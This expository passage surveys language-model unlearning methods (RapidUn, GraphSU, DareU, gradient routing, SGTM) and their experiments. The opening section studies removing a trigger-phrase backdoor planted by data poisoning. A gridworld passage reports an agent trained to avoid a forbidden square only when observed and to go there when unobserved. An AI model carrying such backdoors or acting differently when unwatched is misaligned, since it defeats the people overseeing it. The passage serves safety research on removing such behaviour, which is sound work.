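In *RapidUn*, Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025) tested unlearning with very few examples of the data to be forgotten. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 instruction-answer pairs, 799 of which contained a trigger phrase and an absurd science-fiction answer. They then gave each unlearning method 10 to 80 of the poisoned pairs to forget and 120 clean ones to retain.

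RapidUn is gradient difference with a separate weight for each example. For each pair of examples, it estimates how much training on one would affect the model's loss on the other. The core of the score for a known poisoned example i is

$$S_i=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{j\in K}\mathcal I(i\to j)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j\in B}\mathcal I(i\to j),$$

where K is the set of known poisoned examples, B is the set of clean ones, and 𝓘(i → j) is the estimated influence of i on j. An example gets more weight if it strongly influences other poisoned examples but has little effect on the clean ones. The full score also subtracts influences computed from the poisoned answers alone. RapidUn limits how far the weights can differ and scores the clean examples in a similar way.

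The next table shows how often the model still gave a science-fiction answer to new instructions with the original triggers, and to instructions with new variants of those triggers. Before unlearning, the rates were 84 per cent for the original triggers and 46 per cent for the variants. For a model fine-tuned on all the clean data instead, they were about 5 and 4 per cent.

| Forget examples | Gradient difference, original triggers (%) | RapidUn, original triggers (%) | Gradient difference, new variants (%) | RapidUn, new variants (%) |
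|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 | 24 | 20 | 15 |
| 20 | 31 | 19 | 18 | 12 |
| 40 | 25 | 15 | 13 | 9.7 |
| 80 | 19 | 13 | 10 | 7.8 |

Both methods therefore generalize well beyond the examples they were given. The test instructions were new, and some contained triggers absent from the training data. But most of the improvement came without RapidUn's weighting. With only 10 examples, plain gradient difference cut the rate from 84 to 39 per cent, and RapidUn lowered it by another 15 points. The estimates of influence may not matter much either, because in a separate test with 40 examples, weights based only on each example's loss gave a rate of 17 per cent, compared with 15 for RapidUn.

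The poisoned data are also highly regular, with similar triggers and answers in the same odd style. Even the new triggers are variants of the three families in the training data. A harder test would be to leave one family out of the forget examples and check whether the model still responds to it.

The experiment also avoids the main difficulty of corrective unlearning, because Zhao and colleagues drew the retain examples from data they knew to be clean. If a developer had identified only 10 poisoned examples and picked 120 others at random from the rest of the data, about 12 of those would be poisoned. The retain term would then include more poisoned examples than the forget term. A developer who can check 120 examples by hand can avoid this. A small, clean retain set is therefore more useful for removing the behaviour than a large, contaminated one, though it may protect less of the model's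 other knowledge.

### From requested facts to related ones

Facts are less regular than triggers, and training a model to forget one fact may not affect another. The same fact may also appear in several places in the training data. Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, give the example of a company's plan to buy another for $850 million. If the developer removes the document that describes the plan, a second document that lists the company's largest investment of the year as about $850 million may still reveal the plan.

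GraphSU, a method published in August 2026, starts from the examples in a deletion request, called seeds, and looks for related examples in the training data. It builds a graph in which each training example is a node. The strength of the link between two examples depends on whether they share people or things, relations such as "works at", or values such as a date. It also depends on how similar their texts are and whether they shift the model's internal representation in similar directions.

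GraphSU then spreads a score outward from the seeds. If s gives each seed an equal share of the initial score and P gives the share that each node passes to each of its neighbours, the scores r satisfy

$$r=(1-\rho)\,P^{\top}r+\rho\,s,$$

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the score stays near the seeds. A node scores highly if many short, strong paths connect it to them. GraphSU takes up to 72 of the highest-scoring neighbours and unlearns them alongside the seeds, but with at most about a third of the force.

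Khan and colleagues measured leakage, the share of prompts to which the model still gave an answer very close to the one it should have forgotten. The prompts included paraphrases, other names for the same person, and questions about related facts. The comparison method has the same forgetting objective but unlearns only the seeds. On the fictitious authors in TOFU, leakage was:

| What to delete | GPT-2 Medium, seeds only (%) | GPT-2 Medium, GraphSU (%) | Llama-3.2-3B, seeds only (%) | Llama-3.2-3B, GraphSU (%) |
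|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | 93 | 47 | 94 | 13 |
| Everything about a person | 96 | 55 | 25 | 16 |
| Part of an answer | 100 | 82 | 94 | 87 |

The seeds-only method is a weak baseline in several of these cases. For whole answers on GPT-2 Medium, leakage was 91 per cent before any unlearning, and the seeds-only method did not reduce it. GraphSU applies its forgetting objective to more examples, so some of its advantage may come from the additional unlearning rather than from choosing the right neighbours. Unlearning the same number of randomly chosen neighbours would separate the two explanations.

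GraphSU can also damage retained knowledge. In one run, a small local model extracted the facts for the graph. Leakage on GPT-2 Medium fell to 50 per cent, but the overlap between its answers to retained questions and the correct answers also fell, from 73 to 30 per cent.

GraphSU uses unlabelled training examples, but Khan and colleagues scored leakage only on the facts in the seeds. Their results show that a requested fact becomes harder to reach by indirect routes, but not that the model forgets other facts that belong in the forget set. Their tests of retained knowledge include neighbouring facts, which the model is supposed to keep. Keeping neighbouring facts would be the wrong goal for removing all of virology from a few examples. The graph might still help find candidates for the forget set, although comparing every pair of examples is far easier for TOFU's 4,000 questions than for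 a pretraining corpus.

### Judging the answers with a classifier

A classifier that recognises forget material could classify anything the model writes, including answers about facts that appear in none of the labelled examples. DareU, which Lu, Pan and colleagues introduced in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (May 2026), takes a similar approach. It applies when several data owners have contributed to a model's fine-tuning data and some want their data removed. The developer trains a small classifier to predict which owner's data most likely influenced a piece of text. DareU then uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for answers that the classifier is less likely to attribute to those owners. A second term in the training objective keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the retain set.

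In one example about a fictitious author, the classifier gave the original model's answer a score of 0.9998 for the owner who wanted their data removed. A plausible but wrong answer from a retrained model scored 0.006, and the word "keen" repeated over and over scored 0.28. DareU would therefore rank the retrained model's answer above the gibberish, whereas gradient ascent would rank the gibberish higher.

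This preference may depend on the classifier being imperfect. Nobody's data taught the model to repeat "keen", so a perfect measure of attribution should give that output a score near zero. Lu and colleagues report that DareU balances forgetting and retained performance better than existing methods, even though its classifier only approximates attribution. This suggests that DareU can tolerate some errors in judging the model's answers, but missing labels would cause a different kind of error.

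Lu and colleagues train the classifier on labelled data from every owner and draw the unlearning prompts from a complete forget set. If some of the forget data were labelled as another owner's, the classifier would learn to attribute it to the wrong owner, and DareU could then reward the model for answers that resemble it. The approach's ability to recognise new forget material is promising, but testing it would require holding back part of the forget data from both the classifier and the prompts.

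Unlearning without any examples of the data to forget is even harder. Goel and colleagues mention earlier methods that need few or no examples, but these use either generative models to help remove a whole class or counterfactual examples to remove a bias. Neither approach is easy to apply when the kind of corruption is unknown, because the developer wouldn't know what to generate.

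## Routing forget data to neurons that are later deleted

Gradient routing controls where a model stores knowledge as it learns, whereas post-hoc methods have to find knowledge that training has already spread through the network. Cloud and colleagues train a language model from scratch on all the data, including the forget set, but make the labelled forget data update mainly a small group of extra neurons. They delete those neurons after training. REM does something similar to an image classifier after its ordinary training.

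Gradient routing is meant for incomplete labels. If the labels were perfect, a developer could filter out the forget data before training. The hope is that the model will use the extra neurons for unlabelled forget data too, so that deleting those neurons also removes capability learned from that data.

### Choosing which weights an example updates

In the forward pass, a network computes its prediction layer by layer. In the backward pass, or backpropagation, the training program works back from the loss to compute a gradient for each weight. The gradient measures how a small change in the weight would change the loss, and it determines how the weight is updated. Gradient routing doesn't change the forward pass. In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradients at chosen points in the network by a mask, a set of numbers that depends on the example.

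Let v be any value inside the network, and let u run over the values that the network computes directly from v. For an example z, the masked derivative of the loss L is

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{(v,u)}(z)\,\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u(z)}{\partial v}.$$

If every α is 1, this is the ordinary chain rule. An α of 0 blocks the gradient, and a value between 0 and 1 weakens it. A negative value reverses the gradient, so training makes that part of the network worse at the example.

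Implementing this takes one line of code. If h is a neuron's output and m is its mask, the network passes on m·h + (1 − m)·sg(h), where sg(h) is a copy of h that backpropagation treats as a constant. The two terms add up to h, so the prediction stays the same, but the gradient through h is multiplied by m. This adds almost no computation to training.

The effect appears in a model with two neurons, one original and one added. Each neuron multiplies the input by its own weight, and the prediction is the sum of the two results. Both weights start at 0. A forget example has an input of 1 and a correct answer of 1. The loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.5.

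The model first predicts 0, so the gradient on each weight is −1. Ordinary training raises both weights to 0.5 in one step, which gives the correct answer. Deleting the added neuron then leaves a prediction of 0.5, half of what the model had learned.

With routing, the mask is 0 for the original neuron and 1 for the added one. The first step raises the added weight to 0.5, the second to 0.75, and later steps bring it closer to 1. The original weight does not change. The model still learns the correct answer, but deleting the added neuron returns the prediction to 0.

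### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues call their procedure for removing capabilities Expand, Route, Ablate, or ERA.

The method expands the model by adding neurons with random initial weights to several layers. The neurons go into the MLP, the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time, because earlier research suggested that language models store facts there. In experiments that routed to attention heads, which move information between tokens, deleting the heads hurt retained performance too much.

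They then train the whole model from scratch with routing. Retain text updates every neuron, both original and added. On chosen tokens of labelled forget text, a mask reduces or reverses the updates to the original neurons in the expanded layers. They treat unlabelled forget text as retain text, so it also updates every neuron.

The ablation step deletes the added neurons. The rest of the network has learned to work with those neurons, even on retain text, so deleting them does some general damage. Very brief fine-tuning on retain data repairs much of it.

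### Forgetting the forest stories

The main test used a model with 28 million parameters and 400,000 of the children's stories. About 80,000 of those stories mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. Cloud and colleagues added 64 neurons to each of the first five of the model's eight layers.

Routing was stronger for words more typical of forest stories. "Tree" appeared only in the forget set, and its mask on the original neurons was −0.75. "Bird" was about four times as common in forest stories as in the others and had a mask of about 0.27, so the original neurons learned from it at roughly a quarter of the normal rate. "Fish" and "room" had a mask of 1, the same as in ordinary training. After deleting the added neurons, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 64 retain stories and kept the step with the lowest loss, which was usually the first or second.

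The researchers compared ERA with filtering, RMU, and a modular method called DEMix. Their version of DEMix gives each layer a forget MLP for labelled forest stories and a retain MLP for everything else, and they delete the forget MLPs after training. They hid the labels of a random share of the forest stories and trained at least five models for each setting.

When any labels were missing, ERA raised the forget loss more than the other methods did, including filtering. The paper presents these results in a chart, from which Nardo (2025) estimated some of the values in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*. With half of the forest stories labelled, the forget loss rose by about 0.5 with ERA and 0.3 with filtering. With a quarter labelled, it rose by about 0.25 with ERA and 0.15 with filtering.

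ERA also performed best in a relearning test, in which Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 64 forest stories and recorded the lowest forget loss it reached. The test is mild, since 64 stories are less than 0.1 per cent of the forest stories in the training data.

When every forest story was labelled, the methods ranked differently. RMU produced the highest forget loss before retraining, but retraining undid most of it. Filtering resisted retraining best. ERA had a higher forget loss than RMU after retraining, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers subtracted the general damage that routing had done during training. Applying RMU to a finished ERA model worked better than either method alone.

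DEMix failed whenever any labels were missing, because deleting the forget MLPs made the model better at forest stories. With half of the labels hidden, for example, the forget MLPs would have trained on 40,000 stories and the retain MLPs on 360,000, including the other 40,000 forest stories. The retain MLPs therefore had plenty of training data about forests, and they were better at everything else a story needs.

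### How much of the rise was general damage

ERA's lead came with a higher retain loss, which grew as Cloud and colleagues routed more text. In the first version of their paper, from October 2024, ERA with full labelling had a forget loss of 1.91 and a retain loss of 1.67, compared with 1.47 and 1.59 for a normally trained model. The difference in retain loss became negligible when forget stories made up no more than 5 per cent of the training data, which is encouraging because dangerous material is usually a far smaller share of a real corpus.

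In a run from the same version with 60 per cent of the labels, the forget loss after retraining was 1.53 for ERA and 1.49 for filtering. If ERA raises retain loss in proportion to the amount of text routed, the increase here would be about 0.05, so general damage could explain the whole gap of 0.04. The revised experiment partly addresses this by comparing each ERA model with itself before the deletion, and ERA still did better than filtering when labels were incomplete.

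As a control, Cloud and colleagues expanded a model, trained it without routing, deleted the added neurons and fine-tuned it in the same way. The deletion barely changed the model's forget or retain loss, so the effect in ERA must come from the routing.

A negative mask can raise the forget loss by more than forgetting alone would, because it trains the original neuron in a direction that pushes the prediction away from the correct answer. In the two-neuron model, a mask of −0.75 makes the original weight fall by 0.75 each time the added weight rises by 1. The weights settle at −3 and 4, which add up to the correct answer of 1. After the added neuron is deleted, the model predicts −3, which is much further from the correct answer than the 0 predicted by a model that never saw the example.

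Cloud and colleagues worried about such an "internal tug of war" in the real model. They compared ERA with a model that had never trained on forest stories, and found that ERA's loss on those stories was lower for the routed words but higher for the other words. This suggests that opposition to words such as "tree" was not the main cause of the high forget loss. ERA also seems to have kept some knowledge of the routed words, while its predictions of the other words were damaged more than necessary.

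Samples of the models' writing give the same impression. The researchers trained these models on 1.6 million stories and prompted them with an opening about a big oak tree. The normally trained model wrote about children making a swing near the tree. In one sample, the model that had never seen forest stories wrote fluently, but about a shiny character called Bob who goes shopping for thread. ERA's sentences were incoherent, although they still mentioned squirrels on a branch. Given an opening about a girl called Lily, ERA wrote mostly normal stories with occasional gaps, such as a toy found "under a big, and the boy was very happy", where the missing word is presumably "tree".

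### Removing virology with twenty labelled words

Cloud and colleagues then tried much cruder labels on a 0.7-billion-parameter model. They trained it on about 13 billion tokens of educational web pages, plus roughly half of the biosecurity papers that the WMDP benchmark supplies for unlearning. The only labels were 20 tokens related to virology. Wherever the next token was one of these, the mask sent the update to 80 chosen neurons in each of the first eight layers and almost completely blocked it in the other neurons of those layers.

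After training, they deleted the chosen neurons. To repair the general damage, they fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on about 4 million tokens of ordinary web pages. They then tried to restore the virology knowledge by training for 20 steps on two of the biosecurity papers, and recorded the lowest loss on other biosecurity papers. The table shows how much higher each loss was than before the deletion.

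| Test text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity papers | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Biosecurity papers, without the 20 tokens | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| General web pages | +1.939 | +0.032 |

The deletion alone did not remove virology selectively, since it damaged the model's performance on general text even more than on the biosecurity papers. The case for the method depends on the repair and retraining that followed, which reversed 98 per cent of the damage on general text and 89 per cent of the damage on virology. The remaining rise of 0.182 in the loss on virology means that the model gave the correct token a probability about 17 per cent lower than before the deletion, on average, compared with about 3 per cent lower on general text.

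The second row shows that the model's predictions of words in the papers other than the 20 labelled ones were nearly as badly affected, so the model had not just become less likely to use the labelled words.

When Cloud and colleagues presented the method on an online forum in December 2024, a reader pointed out that the two recoveries were unequal. The model had a wide variety of general text to recover with, but only two virology papers, repeated many times. The researchers agreed the criticism was fair and reported a new test, in which they retrained the model on its original data mixture, including some of the biosecurity papers. They repeated this 12 times with different data. The loss on general text returned almost to its original value, while the loss on virology stayed about 0.1 above it.

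The gap is smaller in the new test but hasn't disappeared. They argued that if routing had made no difference, both losses should have recovered at about the same rate. That isn't certain, because the original mixture contains far more general text than virology, and a damaged model may recover more slowly on a rare subject. Deleting the same number of neurons from a normally trained model would be a useful control. Comparison with a model that had never seen the biosecurity papers would also show whether a rise of 0.1 or 0.18 is most of the possible increase in loss or only a small part of it.

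### Why unlabelled data might follow the labels

Cloud and colleagues explain the results with a hypothesis that they call absorption. It has three steps:

1. The labelled forget data create features in the chosen neurons that are useful for a broader subject. For example, a neuron might come to detect that a story takes place in a forest.
2. These neurons are also active when the model reads unlabelled forget data, so they help to predict it and reduce the error.
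3. With less error left to correct, the other neurons have less reason to learn the same features.

The unlabelled data may also strengthen the features in the chosen neurons, since it updates those neurons too.

The two-neuron model can show absorption at work. Suppose that half of the forget examples have labels, that labelled and unlabelled examples alternate, and that training takes small steps. Every example updates the added weight. With a mask of 0, only the unlabelled half updates the original weight, so it grows half as fast. By the time the two add up to 1, the original weight has reached one third. The other methods can be worked out in the same way:

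| Method | Prediction left after training on half-labelled data |
|---|---|
| Filtering | 1 |
| DEMix | 1 |
| Gradient routing, mask of 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient routing, mask of −0.75 | 0.11 |

Filtering discards the labelled half, but the model eventually learns the whole answer from the unlabelled half. The same happens in DEMix. An unlabelled forget example passes only through the retain MLP, which can't use what the forget MLP has learned. The retain MLP is therefore trained on the full error and learns the answer itself. In gradient routing, by contrast, both neurons contribute to every prediction, and the mask separates only their updates.

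This toy model also suggests caution about the number of added neurons. If there were 30 original neurons for each added one, all learning at the same speed, a mask of 0 would leave 94 per cent of the answer in the original neurons. Real networks don't learn this simply, but absorption probably needs the chosen neurons to learn the relevant features early and well. Nardo similarly warns that the chosen region must be large enough to hold the unwanted knowledge, or the model will store some of it elsewhere.

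The negative mask also leaves less of the answer in the original neuron, because the labelled examples undo part of what the unlabelled ones teach it. This resembles gradient ascent more than absorption. It may explain some of ERA's advantage over filtering on the forest stories, because ERA uses the labelled stories as examples of what not to learn, whereas filtering discards them. Repeating the experiment with a mask of 0 would separate this effect from absorption.

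### Evidence from narrower labels

The forest stories are also an easy case for absorption. The labels were missing at random, and every forest story, labelled or not, contains one of a few keywords. Any feature the model learns for the word "tree" from the labelled stories is therefore useful in most of the unlabelled ones.

The virology experiment used narrower labels, and its mask on the other neurons was so close to 0 that a tug of war is unlikely. The higher loss on unlabelled words in the biosecurity papers fits the absorption hypothesis, but it could also arise if deleting features for "virus" and "DNA" damaged the context that the model needs to predict nearby words.

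In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues labelled a single token, "California", while training a 303-million-parameter model. They routed the updates from that token to one of the numbers that the model passes from layer to layer. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. Changing the number as the model wrote made most of the sampled texts turn to California or other American states.

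So a label on one word can affect where the model represents a whole group of related words. But language models normally represent words with similar uses in similar ways, so "Oregon" might have moved towards "California" without any absorption. The experiment also doesn't show that the model failed to learn about California elsewhere in the model, which removal requires.

The experiment with the smallest labelled fraction uses a game instead of language. An agent moves around a grid of 25 squares and ends the game by reaching a square called Diamond or one called Ghost. The researchers want it to reach Diamond, but they can only sometimes tell which square it reached. The agent can see when they will be able to tell, so the labels are not missing at random from its point of view.

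An agent penalised for reaching Ghost while observed learned to avoid it under observation, but to go there when unobserved if it was closer. An agent trained with gradient routing received the same reward for either square, but the observed games updated separate modules for Diamond and Ghost. The researchers then switched off the Ghost module. With 5 per cent of squares under observation, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much observation.

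This is the best sign that routing can help when the missing labels follow a pattern, but the method needed more than a mask. The agent also had a gating network that chose between the two modules, and the researchers trained it to choose the right one in the observed games. Without the gate, the modules specialised at first but, on average, did not stay specialised. Routing may therefore need something else to keep knowledge in its assigned place when most of the data have no labels.

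None of these experiments directly measured where in the network unlabelled examples caused updates. Shilov and colleagues later did so by comparing gradient sizes in different parts of a network.

### Whether knowledge leaks into the rest of the network

Nardo argues that routing should work better than filtering when labels are wrong, because the model can use the chosen neurons whenever dangerous knowledge would help it predict a mislabelled document. Training would then not push the model to store a second copy of that knowledge elsewhere.

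A commenter on Nardo's post doubted that this would keep the forget data from affecting the rest of the network. Gradients from that data also flow back through the chosen neurons into earlier layers, which could then learn the same material. The commenter estimated a 63 per cent chance, roughly, that the rest of the network would still learn the unwanted behaviour, and learn it noticeably better than a filtered model would. One suggested remedy was to block the gradient just behind the chosen neurons.

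Knowledge could leak in several places in ERA. The mask protects the weights that produce an original neuron's output, but not the weights that carry this output onwards. The forest experiment also had no masks on the attention heads or the last three layers, so these could learn freely from labelled forget stories. Blocking the gradient behind the added neurons would stop only one of these leaks, because each layer's output can also reach the prediction without passing through the MLPs above it.

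The commenter later acknowledged that experiments of this kind already existed. On the forest stories with incomplete labels, ERA had a higher forget loss than filtering, so any knowledge that leaked out of the added neurons was less than what the model learned from the stories filtering missed. With complete labels, filtering resisted retraining better, as expected if some knowledge had leaked. The balance could change in a larger network with more layers to leak into.

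### Whether the cost is acceptable

Jack Sanderson, another commenter on Nardo's post, thought that leading AI companies would choose between the two methods mainly on performance, where filtering has the advantage. With ERA, a higher forget loss came with a higher retain loss. For models that anyone can download, he pointed out that filtered models strongly resist relearning, and he judged from the virology result that routing with partial labels was still well behind. In his view, the main advantage of routing is that developers can use it in many cases where good filtering isn't feasible.

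Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia test supports the concern about performance, because much of this method's high loss on the forget data in that test came from the model learning less of everything.

One author acknowledged in a reply to readers that ERA hurt performance a lot in the forest experiment, and said that masking the gradients of individual parameters rather than neuron outputs could work much better. In another reply, an author estimated a chance of perhaps 40 per cent of finding a more stable configuration that hurt performance less, and saw no point in testing larger models without one. ERA also requires many choices, including which tokens to route, how many neurons to add and how strong to make the masks. Testing each combination means training a model from scratch.

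Some of the downside may be unavoidable because networks naturally reuse features. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, the first half for the digits 0 to 4 and the second half for 5 to 9. In one version, they used separate decoder networks to reconstruct the two groups of digits. Without a penalty on large values among the 32 numbers, a decoder given only the second half could reconstruct both groups almost equally well, with average errors of 0.09 and 0.08. With the penalty, its error on 0 to 4 rose to 0.33.

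Filtering had the same problem. When a network was trained only on the digits 5 to 9, without the penalty, a decoder could reconstruct the other digits from its codes just as accurately. Strokes and curves are useful for every digit, so removing the images of some digits doesn't remove the features needed to represent those digits.

Nardo also argues that a higher cost can be worth accepting because a developer who wants to switch four dangerous subjects on or off independently could in principle train one model with four removable regions, instead of the 16 filtered models needed to cover every combination. Anthropic says that GRAM, the modular method introduced earlier, draws on both DEMix and gradient routing for this purpose.

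### Whether a post-hoc method could do as well

A reader of the original forum post asked whether ordinary fine-tuning could achieve the same result and suggested three comparisons: fine-tuning on the retain set alone, fine-tuning on it with a little gradient ascent, and using Potion on an existing network.

The control run addressed the first suggestion by showing that adding and deleting neurons and then fine-tuning on retain stories had almost no effect without routing. The authors thought RMU represented post-hoc methods well enough to cover the other suggestions. The reader accepted the control but not the use of RMU, because RMU seemed easier to reverse than methods that directly maximise the forget loss.

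The researchers suspected that post-hoc methods can correct small disturbances in the training data but can't robustly remove a broad capability reinforced throughout training. They also argued that the smallest change that makes a model fail at a task may be very different from the smallest change that keeps it from relearning the task. But they agreed that the evidence was limited and that more comparisons would be useful.

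SSD, Potion's predecessor, failed on the swapped image classes, which gives their suspicion some support. REM's success with added neurons on small image classifiers is evidence against it, but Cloud and colleagues could not get ERA itself to work for fine-tuning an already trained language model.

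## Masking parameter gradients when labels are wrong

In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues published a form of gradient routing that masks the gradients of individual parameters instead of neuron outputs.

Selective gradient masking (SGTM) reserves a small part of every layer for the forget set, trains the whole model from scratch, and then sets the reserved part to zero. In a 254-million-parameter model, the reserved part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. The weights into and out of those heads and neurons are the forget parameters, and nearly all the other weights are retain parameters.

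### Three streams of training data

What SGTM does with a text depends on its label:

- Labelled forget data pass through the whole network but update only the forget parameters.
- Labelled retain data pass through the network with the forget parameters switched off, so the retain parameters learn to predict without them.
- Unlabelled data pass through the whole network and update everything.

Switching off the forget parameters for some of the text prepares the model for their removal, a step ERA lacked. The developer has to supply a small amount of labelled retain data for this. On Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues used a random tenth of the articles outside biology.

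The unlabelled stream contains most of the text and most of the forget data that the labels miss. No mask directs the gradients from that forget data to the forget parameters, so SGTM depends on absorption.

### Why a mask on neuron outputs lets knowledge through

An MLP layer takes an input x, computes the neuron outputs a, and combines them into the layer's output y:

$$a=f(W_1x+b_1),\qquad y=W_2a+b_2.$$

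If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, then backpropagation computes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_2}=g\,a^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=W_2^{\top}g,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_1}=\Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\odot f'\Big)x^{\top},$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. ERA puts its mask on ∂L/∂a. A mask of 0 on a neuron freezes the weights in W₁ that lead into it. But the gradient of W₂ depends only on g and a, so the weights that lead out of the neuron go on learning from labelled forget data.

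For example, suppose a retained neuron outputs 1 on a forget example, its outgoing weight is 0, and the correct prediction is 1. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.5, the outgoing weight rises to 0.5 after one step and 0.75 after two. Although the mask has frozen everything that leads into the neuron, the model is still learning the example in a part of the network that will be kept. SGTM also sets the gradient of that outgoing weight to zero.

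A mask on neuron outputs also distorts training in earlier layers. The gradient for those layers passes back through the neurons of later layers, and the mask removes the part that would have come through the blocked neurons. Parameters that should learn from the example then get an inaccurate gradient. SGTM runs the full backward pass and then discards the gradients of the retain parameters, so the forget parameters get the same gradient as in ordinary training. It also masks every layer and the attention heads, which ERA masked only partly.

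The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into updates. AdamW, a common choice, keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients, and repeated zero gradients from forget data would dilute these averages for the retain parameters. SGTM can avoid this by giving each set of parameters its own optimiser, and Roland and colleagues did the same in GRAM.

Shilov and colleagues tested several alternatives on Wikipedia. In one, they let all data update the outgoing weights of the MLP and attention layers. The final retain loss improved, but at equal retain loss the model forgot less than the fully masked model or either filtered model. This supports the idea that outgoing weights are an important source of leakage. In another, they switched off the retain parameters in the forward pass on forget data, so the forget parameters had to predict biology without them. The trade-off between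 retaining and forgetting was similar to that of a filter that drops only biology articles, but the model learned more slowly.

### Spanish stories with missing labels

The first main experiment removes a language. Shilov and colleagues had a language model translate a 466-million-token collection of simple English children's stories into Spanish. The Spanish version has 718 million tokens because the tokenizer, built mostly on English text, splits Spanish words into more pieces. They then trained a 64-million-parameter model for one pass over both versions, with Spanish as the forget set.

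The experiment imitated a classifier that misses forget data by moving a random share of the Spanish stories into the unlabelled stream. With 1 per cent missed, SGTM's final forget loss was almost the same as that of a model trained on no Spanish at all. The loss barely fell as the share of missed stories rose to 20 per cent, or 144 million tokens.

They also varied the rate of false positives, which are English stories that the classifier wrongly marks as Spanish. A filter discards these stories. SGTM trains only the forget parameters on them and then deletes those parameters, so the finished model gains little from them either.

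When the classifier missed some of the Spanish, SGTM had a higher forget loss than filtering at most error rates. The gap was widest when the classifier caught between 40 and 80 per cent of the Spanish stories. When it caught all of them, filtering did as well as SGTM.

SGTM also had a higher retain loss over most of the range. The difference was largest with a good classifier, which catches most of the Spanish and flags little English, and shrank as the classifier got worse. It may have shrunk partly because each model trained for one pass over its text, so a filter with many false positives left its model with less English and less training. On these results, a developer has good reason to choose SGTM if their classifier is mediocre, but little reason if it is excellent.

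Three features of the experiment help SGTM. The missed stories are a random sample, which is the easier kind of gap to handle. Spanish overlaps with English far less than virology does with the rest of biology. The labelled retain stream also never contained any Spanish. If it had, the forget parameters could not have absorbed it, because they are switched off on that data.

### How much the missed data taught the model

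A high forget loss doesn't show directly how much the model learned from the missed stories. Shilov and colleagues therefore convert the loss into an amount of Spanish text, which they call leakage. They train ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and record the forget loss of each. If an SGTM model that saw u missed forget tokens has the same forget loss as an ordinary model that saw n forget tokens, then

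$$\text{leakage}=\frac{n}{u}.$$

In practice they interpolate between the two ordinary models with the closest losses. With 20 per cent of the Spanish stories missed, the SGTM model matched an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Its leakage was

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.007,$$

so the missed stories taught the finished model about as much Spanish as 0.7 per cent of their volume would have taught an ordinary one. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model learns from missed text in the ordinary way. To match SGTM's forget loss here, a filter would have to catch about 99.87 per cent of the Spanish text instead of 80 per cent.

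These figures probably make SGTM look somewhat better than it is. Shilov and colleagues calculated leakage without the logit-bias correction they use elsewhere, to have fewer settings to choose. Leakage therefore counts any uniform drop in the probability of Spanish words, and any general damage from the deletion, as Spanish that the model never learned. The ordinary models have lost no parameters, so they have neither problem. Repeating the calculation with corrected losses, and with ordinary models that have the same retain loss, would show how much the estimate changes.

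Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, at every share of missed stories. For the largest model, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish missed. At 40 per cent, the unlabelled stream contains about 287 million Spanish tokens, so even a leakage of 0.02 is equivalent to training normally on fewer than 6 million.

The reserved part stayed the same size, so its share of the MLP neurons fell from an eighth in the smallest model to a thirty-second in the largest. In the two-neuron model of the last section, nearly all the unwanted knowledge ended up in the ordinary neurons when there were about 30 of them for every reserved one. A trained network evidently behaves quite differently, perhaps because the reserved neurons learn Spanish from the labelled stories early on and leave little error for the ordinary neurons to correct.

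Shilov and colleagues find the trend encouraging and contrast it with data poisoning, where a fixed number of bad documents affects models of every size. But the trend covers only small models, and the larger ones also trained on more text, so it isn't clear whether size or longer training reduced the leakage. Leakage is also a proportion, so if the corpus doubles and leakage halves, the model still learns the equivalent of the same number of forget tokens. Rathi and Radford's filters also became more effective as their models grew.

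### Gradient evidence for absorption

Absorption predicts that unlabelled forget data should mostly change the forget parameters, even without a mask. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a bilingual model that they had trained with perfect labels. They fed it new stories in both languages, computed the gradients with no masking, and measured

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla_\theta L\rVert}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

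for each set of parameters. Dividing by the size of the parameters allows a fair comparison between a small set and a large one.

Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the forget parameters than in the retain parameters, and English stories did the reverse. The forget parameters also responded much more strongly to Spanish than to English. This is the first direct evidence for absorption, which Cloud and colleagues could only infer from losses.

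The evidence is weaker for the retain parameters, which matter most because they remain in the finished model. Their gradients were only slightly larger for English than for Spanish, so unlabelled Spanish would still change them substantially. This seems hard to reconcile with the low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. For example, Spanish text may train the retain parameters to make better use of what the forget parameters compute, which would be of little use once the forget parameters are deleted.

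The test also measured gradients at the end of training, in a model whose forget parameters had already learned from every Spanish story. Absorption has to begin much earlier, when the forget parameters have learned little and some of the Spanish is unlabelled. Measuring the gradients throughout a run with missing labels would be a better test.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The second main experiment uses labels with natural errors. Shilov and colleagues trained the 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, which has 3.7 billion tokens. Wikipedia's classifier scores every article against 64 topics, and the researchers assigned each article to its highest-scoring topic. The forget set was biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the tokens.

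No errors were added to these labels, because articles on other subjects already contain plenty of biology. Some of it also ends up in the labelled retain stream, which had no such contamination in the bilingual experiment.

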